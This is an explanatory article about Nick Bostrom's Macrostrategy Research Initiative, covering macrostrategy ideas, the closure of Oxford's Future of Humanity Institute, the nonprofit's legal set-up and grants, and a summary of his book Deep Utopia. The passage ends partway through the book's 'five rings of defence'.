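# The Macrostrategy Research Initiative: Nick Bostrom's nonprofit and his work since the Future of Humanity Institute closed

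## Macrostrategy and the Oxford institute that studied it

The Macrostrategy Research Initiative is a small nonprofit through which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked since April 2024, when the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the research centre he had founded and led there. Bostrom was born in Sweden and came to philosophy with a background in physics, computational neuroscience and logic. He is best known for the simulation argument, about the chance that we are living in a computer simulation, and for *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller on the dangers of building an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain. The nonprofit is named after macrostrategy, a field of research that Bostrom pioneered and that FHI housed.

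### Macrostrategy and crucial considerations

Bostrom writes on his home page that his research may look scattered but generally has one aim, which is to understand our "macrostrategic situation". He means the larger context in which human civilisation exists, and in particular how present choices relate to long-term outcomes and ultimate values. Macrostrategy is the study of that relation. Bostrom thinks people understand it very poorly, and he compares them to ants that haul needles from one spot to another with little idea of why they do it or whether it is ultimately good. He worries that someone who tries to improve the world without understanding the larger situation may be working hard on things that don't matter, or making matters worse.

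The shorter definition in the EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry covers only how present-day actions influence humanity's long-term future. (The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.) Bostrom's definition is broader because it includes ultimate values. Knowing all of a policy's long-term consequences would not be enough to tell whether they are good, and a good deal of his recent writing is about which outcomes would be good.

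Macrostrategists work with some very general hypotheses. The technological completion conjecture is that civilisation will eventually develop every generally useful technology that is possible, unless it collapses first. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that there may be a level of technology at which civilisations almost certainly suffer devastation unless they have achieved the right kind of global coordination. Nobody can run an experiment on either, and it is fair to wonder whether such questions can be researched at all. FHI had to answer that itself, according to Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who worked there from 2006 until the end, writes that the institute assumed that people can investigate long-term outcomes with some rigour and that the results can bear on decisions.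 Part of its work was to find out how far these assumptions held.

Much of that work was a search for crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that, once noticed, would overturn a judgement about what is worth doing. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) illustrated the idea to a conference audience with a hiker who is fine-tuning a route by compass and working out how much drinking water to pour away, then sees that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the careful reasoning based on it is worthless. Bostrom also offered a more precise definition for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. Given a fixed standard of value and a high-level subgoal adopted as a means to it, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value (the value of the possible outcomes weighted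 by their probabilities) of pursuing that subgoal.

One of Bostrom's examples of a plan that looks good or bad by turns, as more considerations are added, was funding nanotechnology, the precise engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Nanotechnology could benefit medicine, manufacturing and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it. But terrorists or armies could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps nobody should. If it is possible, though, someone will eventually develop it, and it would be better if responsible people did, which favors funding again. Yet if responsible people already have the lead, more money only brings the danger closer and leaves less time to prepare. In one of several further steps, Bostrom reasons that a superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could do nothing about the dangers of superintelligence.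 It would therefore be better for superintelligence to come first, and extra money for nanotechnology would be a mistake.

He called such a sequence a deliberation ladder and saw no clear reason to think he had reached the top of this one. As he pointed out, if the advice reverses at every rung, there is little reason to trust the advice at the one where the thinker happened to stop. He guessed that the problem is so bad in macrostrategy partly because nobody has experience of steering a civilisation over billions of years, whereas billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and have had plenty of feedback on how to do it. He also suggested that humanity may be close enough to a turning point in history to make out some of what will shape the future, but still too far away to see what to do about it.

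Bostrom borrows an approach from chess. Players cannot calculate to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and judge the resulting position by rough signs, such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. Bostrom proposed using the level of existential risk as the rough sign for the long-term future. His matching rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome. He acknowledged that it would sometimes give the wrong answer.

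### Existential risk, AGI and superintelligence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, which would be horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes that humanity will die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the eventual heat death of the universe, so she argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction is catastrophic when it comes too early. Humanity could also lose its potential without dying out, for instance by spreading through space and then failing to do anything worthwhile with what it found there.

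Bostrom gave these risks priority largely because of the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper that Sandberg calls foundational. The paper is also a good example of a crucial consideration. If one adds up well-being across all people, whenever they live, every year of delay in settling the reachable universe wastes an enormous amount of possible good. That seems to be a reason to hurry, but reducing existential risk can matter far more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a civilisation could flourish at a steady level for a billion years. Arriving a century late would lose one ten-millionth of the total good. Cutting the chance of never arriving by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total in expectation, which is worth a delay of ten million years.

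A reader who rejects the paper's assumptions need not accept its conclusion, and Bostrom holds those assumptions less firmly than the paper's fame might suggest. On his home page, he complains that people who have read only part of his work take him for a "consequentialist fanatic" who would back any policy that promised to reduce an existential risk. He explains that many of his papers trace out what follows from one particular set of premises, and that his overall views are more tentative. This caveat is relevant to his later papers as well.

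He writes that he now thinks mostly about AGI and superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence, the title of his book, goes far beyond that. It has an unusual place in macrostrategy because it could be an existential risk itself and could also eliminate others, as in the nanotechnology example.

### The institute, 2005 to 2024

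FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. According to the journalist Tom Ough in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a small portion of the gift paid for a few people for three years. Bostrom started with three researchers in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

The institute's early work was mostly about the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of technology to improve human capacities, and AI became a main subject only later. A European Union grant paid for some of the enhancement work. The staff also drew up a roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying a human mind into a computer) and in 2008 held a conference on global catastrophic risks, accompanied by a book of essays on the subject. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and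 admits that a fair amount of this output may have served the grants more than the institute's real interests.

Around 2010 they concluded that enhancement would matter much less over the coming years than AI and catastrophic risks. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up an AI governance programme, which grew into the institute's largest team. Another group worked on biological threats and moved to forecasting and policy advice when the COVID-19 pandemic began. A late programme studied digital minds, including what sentient AI systems would mean for ethics and policy. Sandberg says the institute regularly found a neglected topic, showed that progress on it was possible, attracted people to it, and then moved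 on to the next.

Money stopped being the main constraint after *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest gift in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI never managed to spend a large part of it. Bostrom puts the institute's peak size at about fifty people, while Sandberg gives around 40 staff in the years just before the pandemic, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. The figures probably differ only because Bostrom and Sandberg counted different people.

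Bostrom ran FHI to keep distractions away from researchers. They did not have to teach and, over time, faced less pressure to publish in journals. Contracts ran for two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30% of hires were offered an extension. Organisational meetings were rare. Sandberg says this light structure helped make FHI what it was, but sometimes backfired as the institute grew.

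### Rival accounts of the closure

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg and Ough give the same order of events, and the Oxford Times also reported that the faculty had shut the institute down. Ough adds that negotiation occasionally eased the hiring freeze, but by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. The governance team had already left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

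The dispute is over why the faculty did this. Bostrom blames "several years of increasing bureaucratic strangulation" and, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, also spoke of a "pressure to conform". Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He reports that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting the money into FHI's account within the faculty took reading and writing 308 emails. An administrator jokingly made this a unit of work called "the Oxford". Jan Kulveit led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI during the first wave, and told Ough that a philanthropic funder had offered to pay for its expansion. The expansion never happened. According to Kulveit, the university found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because it would have gone to outside software engineers.

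These stories all come from FHI's side, though they are specific enough to be believable. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that every former member interviewed for the earlier magazine version of the history believed the freezes and related measures were designed to throttle the institute. Nobody from the faculty has confirmed this motive. The faculty chair who took over in 2018, when several staff say relations got worse, declined to comment.

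Oxford has said very little about the closure. When Ough sent the university a detailed list of questions, it replied with the statement it had already issued. In it, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided after such consideration to close FHI. It recognised FHI's important contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work, but gave no reason for the closure. The only reason on record comes from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had said it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

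Sandberg, unexpectedly, gives that explanation some support. He says so much of the £13.3 million went unspent because of the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring, as well as the freezes. A philosophy faculty that suddenly has to process dozens of appointments, many of them for people who are not philosophers, might well struggle without any ill will. On the other hand, within four months of the closure Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with big-picture thinking about AI as part of its brief. Ough assumes that the university intended it as a replacement. If he is right, Oxford was still willing to host work on the subject, though perhaps not in an institute run the way FHI was.

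Some of FHI's own people put part of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member whom Sandberg praises as a very capable administrator, wrote that in his time "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough collected were small. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. Someone bought a SIM card for a guest and never cancelled it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and its staff say the request was badly received.

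Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, made the criticism more personal when he resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter is better evidence than most later accounts because he wrote it at the time and Ough has read it. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and had let the relationship with the university suffer for the sake of his own research. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom considers it well-meant but says it set the institute back administratively by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, was harsher, telling Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and that Bostrom's stubbornness, though a fine trait in a philosopher, made him poorly suited to run an institute that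 had to deal with university politics.

Sandberg concedes a good part of this. Under the heading "Where we failed", he writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" and that it several times made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university. His admission carries weight because he is also one of the two main witnesses for the account of FHI being suffocated. Ough's comparison of FHI with the Global Priorities Institute also carries weight. That institute worked on similar large questions in the same faculty, and it outlived FHI there. Its output was more recognisably academic, while FHI cared less about papers in prestigious journals, which a former assistant director, Niel Bowerman, called the faculty's currency. An institute willing to follow the faculty's rules could evidently survive there, although that does not make the rules sensible,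 and FHI had more staff and more outside money than the faculty knew how to handle.

The last element is an email that Bostrom sent in 1996, aged 23, to a mailing list of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. To illustrate a blunt way of speaking that he liked, he wrote a sentence to the effect that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he thought it was true, and used a racial slur in describing how others would hear it. By his account, he apologised within a day. In January 2023 he learned that a critic of his ideas, Émile P. Torres, was likely to publish the email, and he published it himself with a new apology. "I completely repudiate this disgusting email", he wrote. He added that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity,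 and that whether genes played any part in differences between groups was outside his expertise. Several people, including some FHI staff, disapproved of the apology as well, and one FHI alumnus called it "insensitive" in conversation with Ough. Torres and other critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that concern for the far future was rooted in eugenics.

The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work. In August 2023 a university representative wrote to him, as quoted by Ough, that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that the university thought his January apology sincere. He returned to his duties, and the decision not to renew the contracts came a few months later. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had played any part in the closure and the university told him it had not. He is the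 only source for that exchange, but the timing is reasonably consistent with it, because the freezes began more than two years before the email surfaced. The controversy may still have reduced goodwill toward FHI when little remained.

During these years the senior staff considered hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could confine himself to research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university altogether. They also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer, which, according to Ough, staff suspect the philosophy faculty of sabotaging. The senior staff could have chosen to leave Oxford, but they were reluctant because they valued the association. Bostrom has since told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. He was abroad, working on a book, when the institute closed, and described the closure as a relief. He said he had had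 enough of academia and was in no hurry to go back.

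## The nonprofit's legal form, staff, funding and remit

Bostrom now works through a private UK company that was already eight months old when FHI closed. Its Companies House page, *MACROSTRATEGY RESEARCH INITIATIVE LIMITED*, lists no resignations and only one officer, a director named Toby Newberry, who took office on 7 August 2023. A UK company must have at least one director from its first day, and Newberry is the only one this company has had, so it must also date from 7 August. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *Nick Bostrom's website now lists him as "Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative"* also puts the registration in August 2023.

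Oxford cleared Bostrom over the 1996 email that same month, before the faculty decided to let the institute's remaining contracts lapse. Someone close to him was apparently already preparing an alternative, which is unsurprising after three years in which FHI could neither hire nor raise money freely. This doesn't show that Bostrom had decided to leave. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his post at the initiative from 2024, the year his Oxford professorship ended.

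### What a sole directorship does and does not show

Bostrom, the founder, is not an officer of the company and never has been. Under UK law, directors run a company and are legally responsible for it, so Newberry can sign contracts on the initiative's behalf and must file its accounts. But the company's members can remove a director by a simple majority vote. Members are the shareholders or, in a company without shares, the people who have promised to pay a small sum towards its debts if it fails. If Bostrom were the only member, he could replace Newberry whenever he liked. Newberry could equally be the only member, or the two could share the votes.

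The list of officers is compatible with any of these arrangements. Companies have to declare that kind of power separately by naming their "people with significant control", who include anyone who holds more than a quarter of the votes or can appoint most of the board.

With only one director, the company has no board in the usual sense. No second director has to approve its budget or can question how it spent a grant. Any outside check has to come from the members, the funders or the law.

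Bostrom probably has the decisive say in practice, whoever holds the votes. The register gives Newberry's occupation as "Chief of Staff", which is normally the title of someone who manages an office for somebody else, in this case almost certainly Bostrom. The company would also have little to do without him.

Bostrom calls the initiative a nonprofit on his home page, but "nonprofit" is not a legal form in the UK. A company can be a nonprofit simply because its rules forbid it to distribute profits to its members. Charity is an additional status, with its own regulator and tax reliefs. "Limited" in a company's name does not show whether it is a charity, only that its members are not liable for all its debts.

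### Three known people

Besides Bostrom and Newberry, the only person visibly connected to the work is Emily Campbell, Bostrom's executive assistant, who handles media and most other inquiries. It is unclear from the home page whether the initiative or Bostrom himself employs her. Newberry came from the same Oxford circle as Bostrom and, according to the forum commenter, had spent a few years at FHI and the Global Priorities Institute.

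Bostrom's home page and CV give his title as "Founder and Principal Researcher", while *Media resources and contact information*, a page on one of his older websites, gives it as "Director of Research". The older site is probably out of date. Its biography mentions FHI's closure in April 2024 but omits *Deep Utopia*, published the month before, and describes him as working on a book about an undisclosed topic. It looks like an earlier text with the affiliation changed. In either case, "Director of Research" would be a job, not a seat on the company's board.

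Bostrom is the initiative's principal researcher, but his home page, the register and the funders' lists name no other researchers, and the home page has no job advertisements. Bostrom has co-authors, such as Carl Shulman, with whom he wrote a paper on digital minds, but nothing there connects Shulman with the initiative. An organisation this small could have a part-time researcher or a contractor without announcing it, so the count of three is a minimum.

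The initiative also appears to have no website. The forum commenter noticed this when Bostrom's new title first appeared, and Bostrom still uses his personal site instead. His CV gives a Gmail address for his assistant and a postal address at St Cross College, Oxford, where his fellowship ended in 2014. The commenter also warns against confusing the initiative with The Macrostrategy Partnership, an unrelated business.

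### Jaan Tallinn's grants

The initiative's largest known funder is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype. He gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises panels of evaluators, called recommenders, to advise him on applications. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes how the fund decides grant amounts.

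Each recommender draws up a marginal utility function for every applicant, an estimate of how much good each additional dollar would do. The estimate usually falls as the grant grows, because the first $50,000 might pay for an essential assistant and the next $50,000 for something merely convenient. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their figures. Software then simulates many ways Tallinn could delegate his money among them (the "S" in S-Process stands for "simulation"), and he makes some final adjustments.

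In 2024, six of the twelve recommenders sat on a Main Track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. The process also included a "synthetic mean recommender", which allocated some money according to the average of everybody's estimates. The Macrostrategy Research Initiative got a recommendation of $154,000, all of it from the Main Track.

A result like that can occur when one recommender is keen and most of the others are not. Suppose one member of the Main Track thought the initiative was the best available use of the next dollar, while the other eleven ranked it far down their lists. That member's share of the budget would go to the initiative, but the average estimate would be too low to attract any money. The fund publishes totals by track and not by person, so this may not be what happened. But the process is meant to work this way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's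 *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and warns against reading the results as the group's average opinion.

The initiative received more than $154,000 because it had won a Speculation Grant of $170,000 before the 2024 round ended. A Speculation Grant is an advance that also guarantees that the recommenders will consider the applicant. If the advance is larger than the eventual recommendation, the applicant keeps the full advance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore lists $170,000 for 2024 in its running list of grants.

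The initiative applied again in 2025. The Main Track recommended $29,000 and the Freedom Track $31,000, with nothing from the Fairness Track or the synthetic mean. One of the six Main Track recommenders was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI manager who had criticised the institute for being uncooperative, but the totals do not show how he rated the application. The combined recommendation of $60,000 was again smaller than the $80,000 advance.

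The initiative probably received $80,000 that year, although the running list shows $60,000 and so appears to contradict the fund's rule. Other entries suggest that the fund changed its bookkeeping. For 2024, the list shows the larger of the recommendation and the advance. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had a recommendation of $53,000 and an advance of $260,000, and it is listed at $260,000. For 2025, the list shows the recommendation even where the advance was larger, as with the Center for AI Safety, which is listed at $289,000 despite an advance of almost $434,000.

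Either way, its share of Tallinn's giving through the fund shrank, from a little under 1% of the $19.9 million associated with the 2024 round to about 0.2% of the $34.9 million associated with the 2025 round. For comparison, the recommenders in 2025 assigned $756,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, once FHI's governance team, though most of that was a pledge to match donations from others.

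The initiative does not appear among the 2026 recommendations, the year the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. It may not have applied, or the recommenders may have turned it down. The fund warns that its list may not show its latest decisions.

### The fiscal sponsor

The $170,000 given in 2024 went to Lightcone Infrastructure, the American nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, rather than directly to the company. The money was for "general support of Macrostrategy Research Initiative". Lightcone was acting as a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations for a project without its own charitable status.

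The donor gives the money to the sponsor, which becomes legally responsible for making sure the project spends it on charitable purposes. The sponsor keeps the records and passes the money on or pays the project's bills, usually after deducting a fee. Fees of 5% to 10% are common, which on this grant would be $8,500 to $17,000, although Lightcone may have charged less or nothing. This arrangement helps American donors, who can normally take a tax deduction for a gift to a US charity but not for one to a foreign company. American foundations also have to do extra checks before they can fund a foreign company.

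Sponsorship is common in this field. Ashgro, a charity that hosts other people's projects, appears repeatedly in the same lists. Sponsorship also let the initiative accept a grant without first setting up an American organisation, and neither grant involves an American entity belonging to the initiative.

By 2025 Macrostrategy Research Initiative Limited was itself the recipient of Tallinn's money, without a sponsor. Its name appears in a column headed "Receiving Charity", but that column also lists commercial companies such as Augur LLC and Seldon Labs, PBC, so the listing doesn't establish that it had become a charity.

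### The Long-Term Future Fund and the initiative's budget

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants from pooled donations as part of EA Funds, reportedly gave the initiative another $150,000 in January 2025 to cover one year of operating costs. This was a large grant for the fund, whose average was about $42,000. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants by the fund since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total.

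Because of its stated purpose, the grant is the best clue to the initiative's size. At $1.30 to the pound, $150,000 is about £115,000. If, for example, a chief of staff earned £50,000 and an executive assistant £35,000, the two would cost nearly £100,000 a year, including the employer's national insurance (a payroll tax) and minimum pension contributions. That would leave just over £15,000 for travel, software and an accountant. One senior academic on £90,000 would use almost all of the grant. It could pay for a small support staff for Bostrom or for a salary like the one he might have had at Oxford, but hardly for both, and certainly not for a research group.

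The three grants total about $400,000 (£310,000), just over 2% of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy awarded FHI in 2018. But if $150,000 covers a year, $400,000 would last two years and eight months, so the lack of a grant from the 2026 round need not have caused a crisis.

The initiative may well have other income. Private donors do not have to announce their gifts, and Bostrom may support himself partly from his books and talks. The company's accounts would not necessarily show other income, because the law has allowed small UK companies to file a balance sheet without publishing their income and spending. A balance sheet would show what the initiative had left at the end of a year, but not who had funded it.

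One of its two known funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed. The fund's managers decided to step back from it in 2026. They explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they believed donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as intended, so they thought it was right to close the fund. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the fund no longer takes applications.

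Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, suits the initiative less well. It mainly backs technical AI safety and AI governance, and prefers funding new projects to covering the running costs of established organisations. Its grants will typically be below $150,000. It will consider work on flourishing futures and digital sentience, both of which interest Bostrom, but expects such grants to be a small minority. Existing organisations can apply with new projects, so the initiative would probably do better to propose a specific piece of governance research than to ask for another year of general support.

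### A field in the name, one person in the remit

The description attached to the Long-Term Future Fund's grant presents the Macrostrategy Research Initiative as a nonprofit that "facilitates and amplifies Nick Bostrom's work". This is much narrower than the name, which suggests an organisation devoted to macrostrategy as a whole. Many people could work on a field that broad, and the organisation could outlast any of them.

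The narrower description fits the evidence better. Bostrom is the only known researcher, and the other two people have jobs supporting someone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are for general support and do not commit the initiative to any particular research. The initiative has not published a research agenda separate from Bostrom's interests.

"Facilitates" presumably covers administration, which Bostrom has good reason to delegate after his years of dealing with the faculty. Amplifying his work could include the audio recordings and translations of many of his papers on his website, the audiobook and Chinese edition of *Deep Utopia*, and media interviews, of which his older biography claims more than 1,000. It is unknown which of these activities the initiative pays for, or how far it paid for the writing itself, including the book, which came out about three weeks before FHI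 closed.

Bostrom's own work covers so much of macrostrategy that the two descriptions of the initiative, as an institute for the field and as an office for amplifying his work, conflict less than they seem to. The conflict would become clear if the initiative hired a researcher who disagreed with him about what mattered most, since only an institute for macrostrategy would have an obvious reason to want such a person.

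## Deep Utopia: purpose and meaning when technology has solved every practical problem

According to Daniel S. Smith's *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's first book since *Superintelligence*, *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*, came out on 27 March 2024. Bostrom was still director of FHI, which closed twenty days later. He is unlikely to have written around 500 pages in the seven months between the initiative's registration and the book's publication. The book therefore belongs to his Oxford years, although most of the discussion of it came afterwards.

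Bostrom (2024) followed a book about the dangers of AI with *Deep Utopia*, which supposes that people build superintelligence safely, govern it well and use the wealth it brings well. He asks what people would then do all day and what would give their lives meaning. He illustrates the problem with a greyhound that chases a mechanical lure around a racetrack and has no idea what it would do if it caught the lure.

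Bostrom wrote the book as a week of lectures by an older version of himself. Three friends attend them and argue about them afterwards, and the assigned readings are fables about a fox who wants to improve the forest and a space heater that inherits a fortune. The form lets Bostrom hedge, and readers who want an argument have to piece it together themselves. A dean cuts off the final lecture before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life. The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) quotes the lecturer's admission that his "actual views are complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning". In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that he had not set out to defend a thesis. He hopes that people who one day have to decide what future to aim for, perhaps in a government or an AI company,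 will read the book first.

### Two earlier essays on posthuman life

Bostrom had long been writing about vastly better lives. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), he defined a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds anything a current human could attain without new technology. He considered three such capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (including appreciating things like music and humour), and enjoying life and responding to it with fitting emotions. He argued that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman in one of those ways.

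Bostrom answers only two objections in the essay, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones and that existing people could not benefit from the change. He does not consider whether the change is feasible, what it would cost or how it would affect society. One of his replies is that people already want some of what he describes, even when they deny it. In a survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% thought living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up smoking, alcohol and stress. More people accepted a long life when it came with sacrifices, which suggests that respondents had not thought carefully about their first answer.

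His other piece from that year, *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), is more of a sermon. Bostrom writes as a reader's possible future self, who urges people to conquer ageing and death, expand their minds and raise their well-being. This future self says life has become almost too good to describe and that Utopians sprinkle pleasure in their tea.

The posthuman in the first essay is 170 years old, plays games no human could follow, and listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. This person also works hard to help others through misfortune and belongs to an organisation that is trying to reduce the suffering of wild animals. *Deep Utopia* considers a world that no longer needs this help. If the misfortunes were over and machines could look after the animals better than the posthuman could, a good part of what makes this life admirable would be gone.

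### Technological maturity and the solved world

A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has nearly all the technological capabilities that are physically attainable. According to *New Book Summary*, a digest by ToSummarise.com, these could include "autopotency", people's ability to modify themselves and their internal states. Bostrom calls a world "solved" if it has reached technological maturity and also dealt with its practical and political problems.

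People in this utopia might still want more than they have. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. However rich the world becomes, one of them will be disappointed. But neither could improve his position by getting a job, because nobody would pay a human to do what an AI does better and more cheaply.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of utopia that people tend to confuse. The oldest is a world without scarcity. Medieval peasants imagined the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were sausages and cheese fell from the sky, as Anthony Cuthbertson recounts in *AI and the meaning of life*. By their standards, anyone with a full refrigerator already lives there. But abundance has not ended work. Nearly a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would by now be four to eight times richer and scarcely need to work.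 Bostrom estimates that they work perhaps 25% less. They have taken most of the gains as extra consumption, much of it to compete with one another.

In a world without jobs, machines would do everything that people now do for pay. Bostrom calls this condition "shallow redundancy" and does not think it is a very deep problem. Aristocrats and pensioners have lived without jobs, some of them very well. He also expects a few jobs to remain. In a 2025 interview with Johnathan Bi (*Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*), he suggests priests, politicians and prostitutes, whose customers may insist on a human being. The writer Calum Chace says even these jobs might not survive if machines became conscious. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book for philosophers, also titled *Deep Utopia*, says Bostrom's answer to the loss of jobs is a culture of leisure, in which schools and society would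 teach people to enjoy things like conversation, nature, art and games.

In a "post-instrumental" world, nobody would need to make an effort for any practical purpose, including private ones like learning a language or keeping fit. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy". People could also reshape their bodies, moods and desires at will, making the world what he calls a "plastic" utopia.

Chace finds the premise implausible. In the past, each solution has revealed new problems, and he expects this to continue, so he prefers the idea of a world that is very good and keeps getting slightly better. He may well be right that new problems will keep appearing, but Bostrom's puzzle does not really depend on their running out. If AI was always better at solving the new problems, people would be just as redundant.

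### The argument from redundancy

All human lives so far have had to fit around necessities like earning the rent and brushing one's teeth. Bostrom compares these to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape, and he wonders what would happen to the human soul without one. His reasons for worrying can be set out in five premises:

1. At technological maturity, machines can do every task at least as well as a person can, and with less trouble.
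2. Someone who wants only the result of a task then has no reason to do it personally.
3. People do a great deal for the sake of results, even in their free time.
4. If the result is a change in the person, such as strength, knowledge or a better mood, technology can change the body or brain directly.
5. A life has purpose only if it contains worthwhile goals that take the person's own effort.

If all of these are true, people at technological maturity would have far less purpose than people do now. If a meaningful life needs purpose, their lives would have less meaning too. Direct changes to the body and brain make the problem deep. Without them, someone who had lost a job to a machine could still decide to learn Greek, and would have to study to learn it.

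Bostrom applies the argument to ordinary pastimes, such as spending a Saturday shopping for a coat. An AI that knew the shopper's taste better than she did could send her the right coat before she left the house, while searching for one herself would take all day and probably end in a worse choice. She would still have a reason to go if she enjoyed wandering around the shops with a friend, but she would then be going for the company rather than to find a coat.

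People would also no longer need to exercise to stay fit. A pill could replace a workout, or tiny robots could condition a person's muscles while she slept. If she runs for the calm feeling afterward, a change to her brain could supply that too. She would still have a reason to run only if she valued running itself.

Learning would probably remain necessary for longer. Bostrom explains to Bi that a machine that put knowledge straight into a brain would have to read the current state of perhaps trillions of connections between neurons, work out what they encode, and alter them without damaging existing memories or changing the personality too much. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence. Until then, reading and thinking remain the best way to make detailed changes to one's mind. He adds that people with very long lives may not want all the answers at once, because ignorance could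 become scarce. They might save some of it for a special occasion, like a good bottle of champagne.

Bringing up a child is the hardest case for the argument. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, and writes that one might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Parents who cared only about how their children turned out should then let the substitute raise them. Few would, though not necessarily out of selfishness. Bostrom tells Bi that continuing an existing relationship between two particular people has value. If a robot secretly replaced a mother and nobody could tell the difference, the child might get better care but would no longer have a relationship with its mother, which anyone who cares about truth in relationships would count as a loss.

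Bostrom compares the idea of deep utopia to a particle accelerator, because extreme conditions let us study the basic constituents of human values. For example, parents today are almost always both useful to their child and close to their child, so they never have to ask which matters more to them. They would have to ask once a machine was more useful than they were. The argument from redundancy still applies to changing diapers and helping with homework, but it doesn't show that a parent has no reason to be there. Even so, Chace adds, raising children could fill only a small part of a very long life.

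### Five defences

Bostrom sets out what he calls five rings of defence against futility. The outermost is pleasure, which the book calls "hedonic valence", and each of the others adds something for readers who find the previous answer insufficient. He leaves aside the removal of disease, poverty and other miseries, though he thinks this might be reason enough to want such a world.

Bostrom complains that intellectuals are too quick to sneer at pleasure. They picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress, but at technological maturity people could have pleasures far greater than any drug now gives, without the squalor or the aftermath. He thinks those who scorn such pleasures might change their minds if they could try them, and that pleasure, though intellectually uninteresting, may turn out to be the most important single thing.

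His next ring is the texture of experience. People could take pleasure in activities such as contemplating beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness, and could enhance their minds to appreciate more. Bostrom notes that this resembles some traditional ideas of heaven, in which the blessed feel love and joy from contemplating God.

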